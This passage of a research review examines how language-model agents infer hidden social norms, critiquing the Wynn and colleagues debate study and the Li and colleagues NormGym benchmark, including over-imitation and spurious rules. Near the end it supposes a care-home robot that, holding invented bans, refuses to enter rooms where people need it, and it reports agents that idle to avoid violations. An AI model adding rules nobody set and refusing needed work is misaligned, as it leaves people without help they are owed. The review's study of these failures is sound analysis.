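Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with two taboos avoided it better than those with one, probably because the agents had more practice at punishing early on. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with two did. The second taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, and its benefit varied irregularly with the number of agents and the difficulty of the problem. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the version published in 2022, claims that pointless rules can improve a group's ability to enforce norms that do affect welfare. Its title uses "spurious" for real norms that are pointless,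 whereas this section uses the word for habits mistaken for norms.

A newcomer who ignored the harmless taboo because it had no purpose would usually lose points. The berry is worth 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating it gives a net gain only if fewer than about one offence in nine leads to punishment. The experiment is less informative about how to identify a norm, because the program itself marks the offenders and rewards those who punish them.

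Knowing which norms are arbitrary can still help a newcomer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that arbitrary norms can vary between groups for any reason or none, whereas important ones should vary only where there is a cause. So a newcomer who moves to another college should be more confident of finding speed limits there than lion-patting. An agent that cannot follow every norm should give up the arbitrary ones first.

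### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues test language models on the attribution problem. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, answers hard multiple-choice questions alongside two established members of a community, both run by GPT-5 Nano. If the newcomer's message follows the community's norm, the members share their answers and reasoning, which help it answer correctly. Otherwise, it receives only the words "No response."

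Each run has 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other at first, then takes part more as the run goes on. The 48 norms are all arbitrary. Thirty-eight come from or resemble those in IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as including a dagger symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell. The other ten use invented words, for example replacing "therefore" with "plok".

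In most conditions, a separate component called a normative module edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. The module can run on a more capable model than the newcomer does. There were four designs:

| Module | Evidence it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Members' conversations | Rewrites the message to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Members' conversations | Writes a rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
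| Contrastive | Members' conversations and the newcomer's refused messages | Looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Members' and newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be, combines this with its own guess, then edits |

Without a module, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs some explicit mechanism for norms in addition to memory. But the prompt for this condition contains no mention of a norm, and it includes an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. The comparison therefore shows that the models seldom guessed that a hidden rule was the obstacle. They might have done better with the same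 memory and a one-sentence instruction to look for a rule.

With modules, success depended heavily on the kind of norm:

| What the norm requires | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 0.61 |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 0.42 |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 0.32 |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 0.30 |
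| Using a word an exact number of times | 0.17 |

Scores also depended on the model inside the module, with Gemma 4 31B averaging 0.69 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and 0.35 for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best and most consistent design, at 0.61. Infer + Edit ranged from 0.06 with Qwen to 0.63 with Gemma, because an error in the description carries over into every later edit.

These rates reflect both how well a model works out the norm and how well it writes a message that obeys it. Using "true" exactly twice is hard for a language model even when it is given the rule. Some results are also difficult to explain as failures of inference. With Qwen, Direct Edit opened messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" under 2 per cent of the time when the norm required that word instead. The Contrastive module's editing prompt bans special characters,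 which many of the norms require, and this may explain some of the module's zero scores.

### Copying the habits with the rule

In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, taken from the same list as the norms. Wynn and colleagues measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one habit. Across models and modules, newcomers that followed the norm better also over-imitated more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Newcomers with the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take refusals into account, over-imitated less than those with Infer + Edit, but still did so a good deal.

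The comparison between copying and following the norm is weaker evidence than it appears, because the newcomer has several habits to copy and only one norm to follow. If it independently copied each of three habits 30 per cent of the time, it would copy at least one in 66 per cent of interactions. A message can also happen to contain a habitual word that is in ordinary use, such as "side". The paper describes no correction for either effect.

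The written descriptions of the norm are stronger evidence because they show which rule each module inferred. In one run the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the Theory of Mind module's description required every response to contain the lightning symbol, a star, "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's description omitted the star and required "velmish", which was only a habit. Modules that described the true norm more accurately did not over-imitate less, because they tended to list the habits alongside it.

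This error differs from the double-counting that led Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner to infer false norms. Their learner could give each rule its own probability, whereas three of these modules write a single description of the norm and edit the message to fit all of it. They cannot mark one element of the description as certain and another as doubtful.

### When copying has a price

A newcomer that isn't sure whether the word "velmish" is compulsory loses nothing by using it. Even a 5 per cent chance that it matters would justify including it, so copying it does not show that the newcomer has mistaken the habit for a rule. A burdensome habit is a better test, because copying it is sensible only if the newcomer thinks it is probably required.

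Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that use up many of them, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet (about 110 words), writing at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning, or writing alliterative sentences from A to Z. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply with nearly every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model, both fell by more than 50 per cent with every module.

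They take this to mean that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. That may be right, but the design doesn't isolate it:

| | No word limit | 200-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short habits | First over-imitation experiment | Not reported |
| Long habits | Not reported | Costly experiment |

The experiments differed in both the word limit and the length of the habits. The limit could reduce accuracy without any copying, because some questions take more than 200 words to work through. The long habits could hide the norm, since a dagger symbol is harder to spot in a message that starts with a sonnet. Only the two missing conditions would separate these effects from the harm caused by copying. The first column is also uncertain, because the only newcomer prompt printed in the paper already asks for fewer than 200 words.

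The results for the costly test include accuracy and norm-following but not how often newcomers copied the long habits. The drop was largest for the combinations that had over-imitated most, and Wynn and colleagues infer from this that copying continued. But those combinations had also followed the norm best, so they had the most room to drop. Counting the sonnets would show directly whether newcomers kept copying.

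### Why children copy needless actions

Psychologists have long studied over-imitation in children. In a typical experiment, an adult takes a toy out of a box but adds an unnecessary step, such as tapping the lid, and the child copies it. *The hidden structure of over-imitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) argues that children come to believe the step helps to open the box. As evidence, the paper reports that children often keep copying the step under time pressure and even after direct warnings.

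The rival explanation is that children think the step is part of how the task is supposed to be done. A child who thinks this should expect everyone to include the step and regard leaving it out as a mistake (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018), so the two explanations predict different reactions when someone else omits it. A norm may also belong to one setting, in which case children should copy less, and criticise others less, when the setting changes (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2015). Children in the first study of that paper did copy less in a new context. Results from Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also favoured the normative explanation over both causal confusion and a wish to bond with the adult.

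On this account, a child who taps the lid has guessed at a norm, and may well be right. Wynn and colleagues accept that over-imitation can be a sign of developing normative competence. But they argue that children, unlike the models, copy selectively. They cite *Rational over-imitation* (2016), by Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied unnecessary actions less when copying had a material cost.

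The contrast is less clear in the wider literature, where people copy selectively in some conditions and not in others. Zhao (2023) found that children given the goal of building a tower copied the demonstration faithfully even when this meant losing a significant part of their reward. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports almost indiscriminate copying by children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites findings that adults copy pointless actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. By contrast, *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* reports that children copied more when they could not see how a box worked, and that 6- and 7-year-olds also took account of whether the demonstrator had been taught.

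Speidel (2021) points out that in experiments with children, unnecessary actions make a sequence longer and harder to process, so a child may fail to reproduce it because of memory rather than choice. The long habits in the debate experiment have the same confound. A fair comparison would give children and models the same habit, with and without a disadvantage to copying it, and count how often each group copied it.

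### Do the models lack normative competence?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current language models are good at copying behaviour but cannot yet identify which behaviour a community enforces. A narrower reading is that these modules followed their prompts and had little chance to correct themselves.

Direct Edit is the clearest case. Under its prompt, the module must make a message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts. A habit is a communication pattern, so a module that copied "velmish" was following its instructions. Under the Theory of Mind prompt, the module must identify what is present in every member's message but absent from the newcomer's, which can be a habit as well as a rule if every member shares the habit. The module must also check that every message from the newcomer breaks the proposed rule, and this check counts against the correct answer once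 the newcomer starts to comply.

The feedback can also easily leave a newcomer stuck. If it copies the symbol and all the habits, it gets a useful reply, which is consistent with every rule it might be considering. Like the walkers who pat the lion and go round the lawn, it will never learn from its own successes that the habits are optional.

However, the members' messages should often have contained the missing evidence, because the paper describes the habits as belonging to individual members. If one member never wrote "velmish" and the other still replied, the word could not have been compulsory. The module that listed four compulsory elements had instructions to check its rule against every member's message, so it made a plain mistake unless both members had all three habits. It did not receive the speakers' names, but it did not need them to detect that some messages lacked the word.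 This case and the one in which the Contrastive module chose the habit and missed the rule are the best evidence for Wynn and colleagues' view.

On balance, the experiments show that these combinations of model and prompt often fail to separate a rule from a habit, including some that were told to look for the difference. The claim about current language models in general goes further than the evidence, because the modules ran on only a few models, none of them among the strongest available in 2026. Gemma 4 31B was also much better than the other two at following isolated norms, so larger models may not fail in the same way. Li and colleagues' *NormGym*, which also tests newcomers with distracting behaviour, provides a separate check.

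### Ways to expose a spurious norm

One remedy is to compare acts that the group punishes with acts that it accepts. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules do this, and they over-imitated less than Infer + Edit, which uses only successful messages. The improvement was limited, probably because the compared messages were very different. A newcomer's refused message lacks the symbol, the star and "velmish", so it cannot show which omission caused the refusal. The comparison works best between two nearly identical messages, one accepted and one refused.

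A newcomer can create such pairs itself by changing one behaviour at a time. Wynn and colleagues recommend that future systems check whether the community would have refused a message without a particular behaviour, though they did not build one that does. Suppose a newcomer to their community has found that messages containing the lightning symbol, the star, "side" and "velmish" all get replies. It sends four more, each leaving out one element. If the norm requires only the lightning symbol, the community refuses the message without it and replies to the other three, which shows the newcomer what the rule is. The newcomer loses access to the discussion for only one of 150 rounds.

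Some evidence suggests that people reason about causes in a similar way. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues found in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* that the actions children copied depended on statistical evidence about what made a toy work and on whether the demonstrator seemed to be teaching them. If a toy plays music whether or not the adult knocks on it first, a child has reason to leave out the knock. However, these experiments concern physical causes, whereas leaving out an action that a norm requires can offend people.

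Testing a norm by breaking it is a bad idea when the breach does harm or the group is unforgiving. The Awá man with the bright feathers seems to have suffered for years because of his experiment. The visitor to the college can reduce the risk by leaving the grass alone and first testing the lion, since he already suspects that paying attention to it is a mere habit. He could ignore the lion himself or wait for somebody else to do so. When members of a group have different habits, an observer can test norms without breaking them himself, as long as he records who did what and how the others responded.

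The simplest remedy is to ask a member, as Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents did in the park. Wynn and colleagues did not test this. Their newcomer could in principle ask whether "velmish" is compulsory, but it would first need to write a message that the members would answer.

Members can also be wrong about their own norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites evidence that children and adults disapprove of behaviour merely because it is unusual for a group, even when the group is a species of animal. A student who has patted the lion every day for three years may sincerely tell a visitor that patting it is required. The visitor would learn more by asking what happened to the last person who didn't pat it.

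## How reliably language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

A language-model agent learns norms reliably only if it can usually state a norm, follow it while pursuing another goal, and apply it in new settings. Any one of these abilities can fail without the others failing. For example, a visitor to a college might correctly describe the rule against walking on the lawn but still cut across because he is late. Or he might walk around one lawn only because others do, then walk straight across the lawn in the next courtyard.

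### Recalling norms and acquiring them

Language models already know a great deal about everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The model estimated the average rating Americans would give each one, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the group's view than any of the 555 people in the study. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 98 per cent of them.

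The comparison gives the models an advantage, because they predicted the average rating while each person gave their own. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate behaviour are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is plausible, but someone who doesn't mind swearing in a bar may still know that other people mind it.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because only the human ratings took hymns and prayers into account. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

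Models are less good at using norms that nobody mentions. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use norms to work out which object a speaker means. For example, a robot told to clear away the glass may have to infer that the speaker means the empty one. Even the strongest models tested struggled to do this consistently, particularly when the norms were implicit or in conflict.

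Even a model that got all 555 ratings right could still be lost in a community whose rule appears in no text.

### Fifty hidden norms

Li and colleagues built *NormGym* to test whether agents can learn norms rather than recall them. A newcomer shares a small grid with five to nine other agents. The grid is laid out as a café, library, bank or other public place. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt to mark its social group. The newcomer has to reach one target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. At each step it can move one square or wait.

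One hidden norm is in force at a time, out of 50 arbitrary ones in four families:

| Family | Norms | Example | What the newcomer has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | The square it is entering |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on two turns in a row | The clock, or its own past moves |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue one step to the left of the counter, then straight back | Where the others are standing |
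| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right | Who belongs to which group, or which places are taken |

The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in the café, where a red cross visible to everyone marks a violation for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent punished. The newcomer writes down its guess at the norm and states how confident it is.

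Li and colleagues freeze the last guess and then run six tests. Three use the café with new starting positions and goals, and three use a layout the newcomer has never seen. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply just by pursuing its goal efficiently.

The main score is joint success, the share of tests in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation. The score has to include the goals because an agent can avoid violations by waiting. Reinforcement-learning agents trained for a million steps on each norm, with a penalty for violations, waited on about 55 per cent of their steps in the café tests, and in about a fifth of those tests they did nothing but wait. One version without penalties for violations or collisions reached all its goals in the café, but its joint success was only 6.7 per cent.

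### How often the newcomers succeeded

The table gives joint success in the café, followed by joint success in new layouts:

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% / 69.4% | 48.5% / 54.5% | 66.7% / 54.2% | 30.3% / 24.2% | 55.3% / 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% / 44.4% | 45.5% / 57.6% | 20.8% / 29.2% | 48.5% / 36.4% | 44.0% / 40.7% |
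| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% / 36.1% | 0% / 0% | 37.5% / 14.6% | 15.2% / 15.2% | 24.0% / 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% / 100% | 84.8% / 84.8% | 91.7% / 83.4% | 84.8% / 87.8% | 90.7% / 88.7% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm. Telling the model the norm raised its joint success in the café by 47 percentage points. The remaining failures, about 9 points, must have had other causes, such as poor planning. Opus 5 was not tested this way, but it scored 95.7 per cent for reaching its goals, so it could do the errands.

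Four smaller models had joint success rates between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. They also scored below 50 per cent for reaching their goals, so their results are weaker evidence about norm learning in particular.

The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it appears in the table. Each model had only one learning period per norm, and all three café tests of that norm used the same frozen guess. If those tests always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of a score near 50 per cent would be about 7 points, compared with a gap of 11 points between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

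The human score of 88.0 per cent is based on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so Li and colleagues took the best of about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed for 88 per cent of norms. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Opus 5. The score does show that people can solve most of these problems, which is all Li and colleagues wanted it to show.

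Opus 5's score of 55.3 per cent would be poor for an agent that had to follow several norms. If there were five, and its results on each were independent, it would pass a test of all five without a violation about one time in twenty. Ordinary situations are easier than this, because the shortest route doesn't usually break a rule.

### Carrying a norm to a new place

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol kept more than 90 per cent of their joint success when they moved to a new layout, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 70 per cent.

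GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 25 points on access norms but rose by 12 on procedure norms. One possible reason is that a rule about moving only on even-numbered turns means the same everywhere, whereas a newcomer might have described a forbidden area by its position in the café. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each family of norms had 11 or 12 members.

Written rules seem to have transferred better than the behaviour learned by the reinforcement-learning agents, whose joint success fell from 8.0 or 12.7 per cent, depending on the version, to 2.0 per cent. This is weak evidence for explicit rules, because even without penalties those agents often failed to reach their goals in a new layout. They had trouble finding their way as well as following the norm.

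These tests cover only part of what a newcomer needs. In each one, the newcomer is told in the instructions that it is still among the same group and should apply the norm it inferred, so it never has to decide whether the norm still holds, as a visitor to Selwyn must when moving from one lawn to the next.

### What changed their minds

Li and colleagues also tracked the newcomers' written guesses over the 200 steps, using GPT-5.6 Sol to score each one from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the right rule in any wording). The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well below 7. The newcomers kept breaking the norm after that, so they were still receiving evidence that something was wrong.

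The judge was one of the models being tested, so it might favour guesses written in its own style. Human raters checked 300 of its scores, agreeing with about 70 per cent and disagreeing with 14 per cent. They saw the judge's score and reasons before answering, which probably made agreement more likely.

Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after others complied. Most of the human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are poor at learning from other people's behaviour.

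The set-up may have exaggerated this difference. In the prompts printed with the paper, the newcomer's own penalties appear in words and enter its memory, which covers the last ten steps and up to five earlier penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a cross in the picture. After that step, the newcomer has no record of the penalty unless it mentioned the cross in its reasoning, so it could end up learning mainly from its own penalties.

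Compliance is also weaker evidence than a penalty, so even an ideal observer would revise its guess less after seeing compliance. Showing that models neglect this evidence would require comparing them with an ideal observer that saw the same moves.

At step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It still believed this at step 96, after seeing others make 173 such moves without a penalty, and it revised the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Every violation in *NormGym* is penalised with a cross, so one unpunished move should have been enough to disprove the rule. Even if only one violation in twenty were penalised, the chance of 173 going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000, so unreliable penalties are an unlikely explanation. Limited memory doesn't explain the failure either, because the last ten steps would typically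 have included about 30 of the moves.

A simple program that checked the rule against each move would have dropped it at once. The newcomers in these tests kept a single written guess and decided for themselves when to revise it. Gelpí and colleagues' method, in which the language model proposes several hypotheses and an ordinary calculation weighs them, might avoid this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues did not try it, so their scores reflect how these models perform with one fairly simple design. They also limited each reply to 4,048 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

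### The right rule with extra ones attached

The final guesses often contained several rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split each guess into separate rules and compare them with the true norm.

Opus 5 often wrote four or more rules for a single norm. Of its rules, 43 per cent were spurious additions to the true norm, 29 per cent repeated general instructions such as avoiding collisions, and only a small share were at least partly correct. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34 per cent of them were at least partly correct. Many of the smaller models' guesses contained one rule or none.

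These percentages make Opus 5 look worse than it was. A newcomer that found every norm but added three other rules each time would have only 25 per cent of its rules right. The extra rules are still a problem, because if Opus 5 averaged four rules per guess, it inferred nearly two spurious rules for each real norm.

Many of the spurious rules were about places to keep out of. Rules about zones and regions made up 41 per cent of Opus 5's spurious rules and 22 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Others concerned timing, queues, doors and giving way. In one example, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, including where to join it and when to move up. It then added rules requiring a particular route to the exit and keeping clear of the queue lane, the doorways and a display area.

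Joint success hardly penalises extra bans. A newcomer that avoids a harmless part of the floor takes a longer route, but it can still reach its goals within the 100 steps allowed without violating a norm. Extra bans reduce behavioural recall but not behavioural precision, as defined earlier. This may explain how Opus 5 had both the best score and so many false rules. In a care home, a robot with the same beliefs might obey every real norm and still refuse to enter rooms where people needed it.

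### Two studies of copying

In their debate study, published a month earlier, Wynn and colleagues found that newcomers copied habits along with the norm. Li and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time, and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced. This was leaving by the same door for procedure norms, and waiting a turn after every move for access and allocation norms.

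GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time with six of the eight norms. Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade the use of a particular door. Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the extra behaviour, waiting after every move, for the norm. However, when the bottom door was forbidden, it missed that rule and explained the others' pauses by inventing rules about queueing and right of way, so the distractor still led it to infer false norms.

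The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Debate community | *NormGym* distractor test |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferring the norm | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sanction | "No response." to a whole message | A red cross after a single move |
| Others who break the norm | None | One agent during learning |
| Unenforced behaviour | Several habits of individual members | One habit shared by all the others |
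| Norms | No selection for earlier success | Eight that the model had already solved |
| Main measure | How often the newcomer copied a habit | Goals reached without a violation |

The choice of norms probably matters most. The evidence for these eight norms had been easy for GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret, and none came from the coordination family, where it did worst. A habit might do much more harm when the model is only half sure of the norm. The selection can also exaggerate the harm, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall on a repeat test, so some of the decline on the two door norms could be bad luck.

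The sanctions also differ in how far they narrow down the mistake. A cross after one step to the left has only a few possible causes, but a message of 150 words could have been refused for its length, its opening, its symbols or any of its words. Members of the debating community also never break their own norm, so the newcomer there can't learn from seeing others punished.

Success in *NormGym* doesn't rule out copying, either. A newcomer that waited after every move, like the other agents, would take longer but could still reach its goals without a violation. By the debate study's measure, it would have copied the habit every time. The test shows only that the habit usually did not displace the true norm.

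Newcomers write down largely similar things in the two studies. Opus 5's queue rule with its extra keep-out areas resembles the debate newcomer's list of one required symbol and three optional habits. In another debate, the norm was to include the phrase "As an AI language model". One module inferred this norm, but also inferred that messages had to give clear, structured reasoning in line with economic or scientific principles. Wynn and colleagues did not count the second inference as over-imitation because nobody had planted that behaviour. Their over-imitation rates therefore exclude some false rules of the kind that the *NormGym* analysis includes.

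Wynn and colleagues claim that insufficient prompting or scale doesn't fully explain the weakness. The *NormGym* results suggest that scale matters more than this claim implies. The three strongest models did far better than the small ones, partly because they were better at the errands, but they still added false rules. The two papers share two authors, Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

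### Training a model to learn norms

If models are poor at learning norms, a natural response is to train them to do it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate copy for each family, so every new norm resembled some that the copy had practised. There were four kinds of training:

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
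|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an efficient move that the norm allows | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model became much better at each exercise, even with norms it had not practised on, but little of this carried over to learning a norm from scratch. The best result was seven successes in 51 tests (13.7 per cent), from a single training run.

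Practice in judging others may have contributed to those seven successes. Better navigation does not explain them, because the model trained only to choose moves was almost as good at reaching its goals as the model with combined training, but succeeded jointly only once. Training only on judging did not help, but the model trained that way also missed the preliminary training on successful examples that the others received, so the comparison is unfair.

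After every kind of training, the models still hardly changed their guesses about the norm when they saw other agents comply or receive a penalty. A small model may be a poor starting point. The training exercises also used isolated moments and did not directly reward better guesses, except when the model had to pick the norm from a list. A more direct approach would be to reward a model for abandoning a rule as soon as others break it without a penalty.

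### Models that nobody has tested

The models in *NormGym* were no longer the newest when the results appeared. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reported the announcement of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several more released between 9 and 18 November, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Nobody seems to have published *NormGym* scores for any of these newer models.

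Even among the three strong models, joint success in the café ranged from 24 to 55 per cent, so a newer model could plausibly do much better. A retest would be more informative if it also gave each newcomer a written record of other agents' penalties. If the newcomers then learned from those penalties as readily as from their own, the design of their memory would explain much of their apparent weakness.
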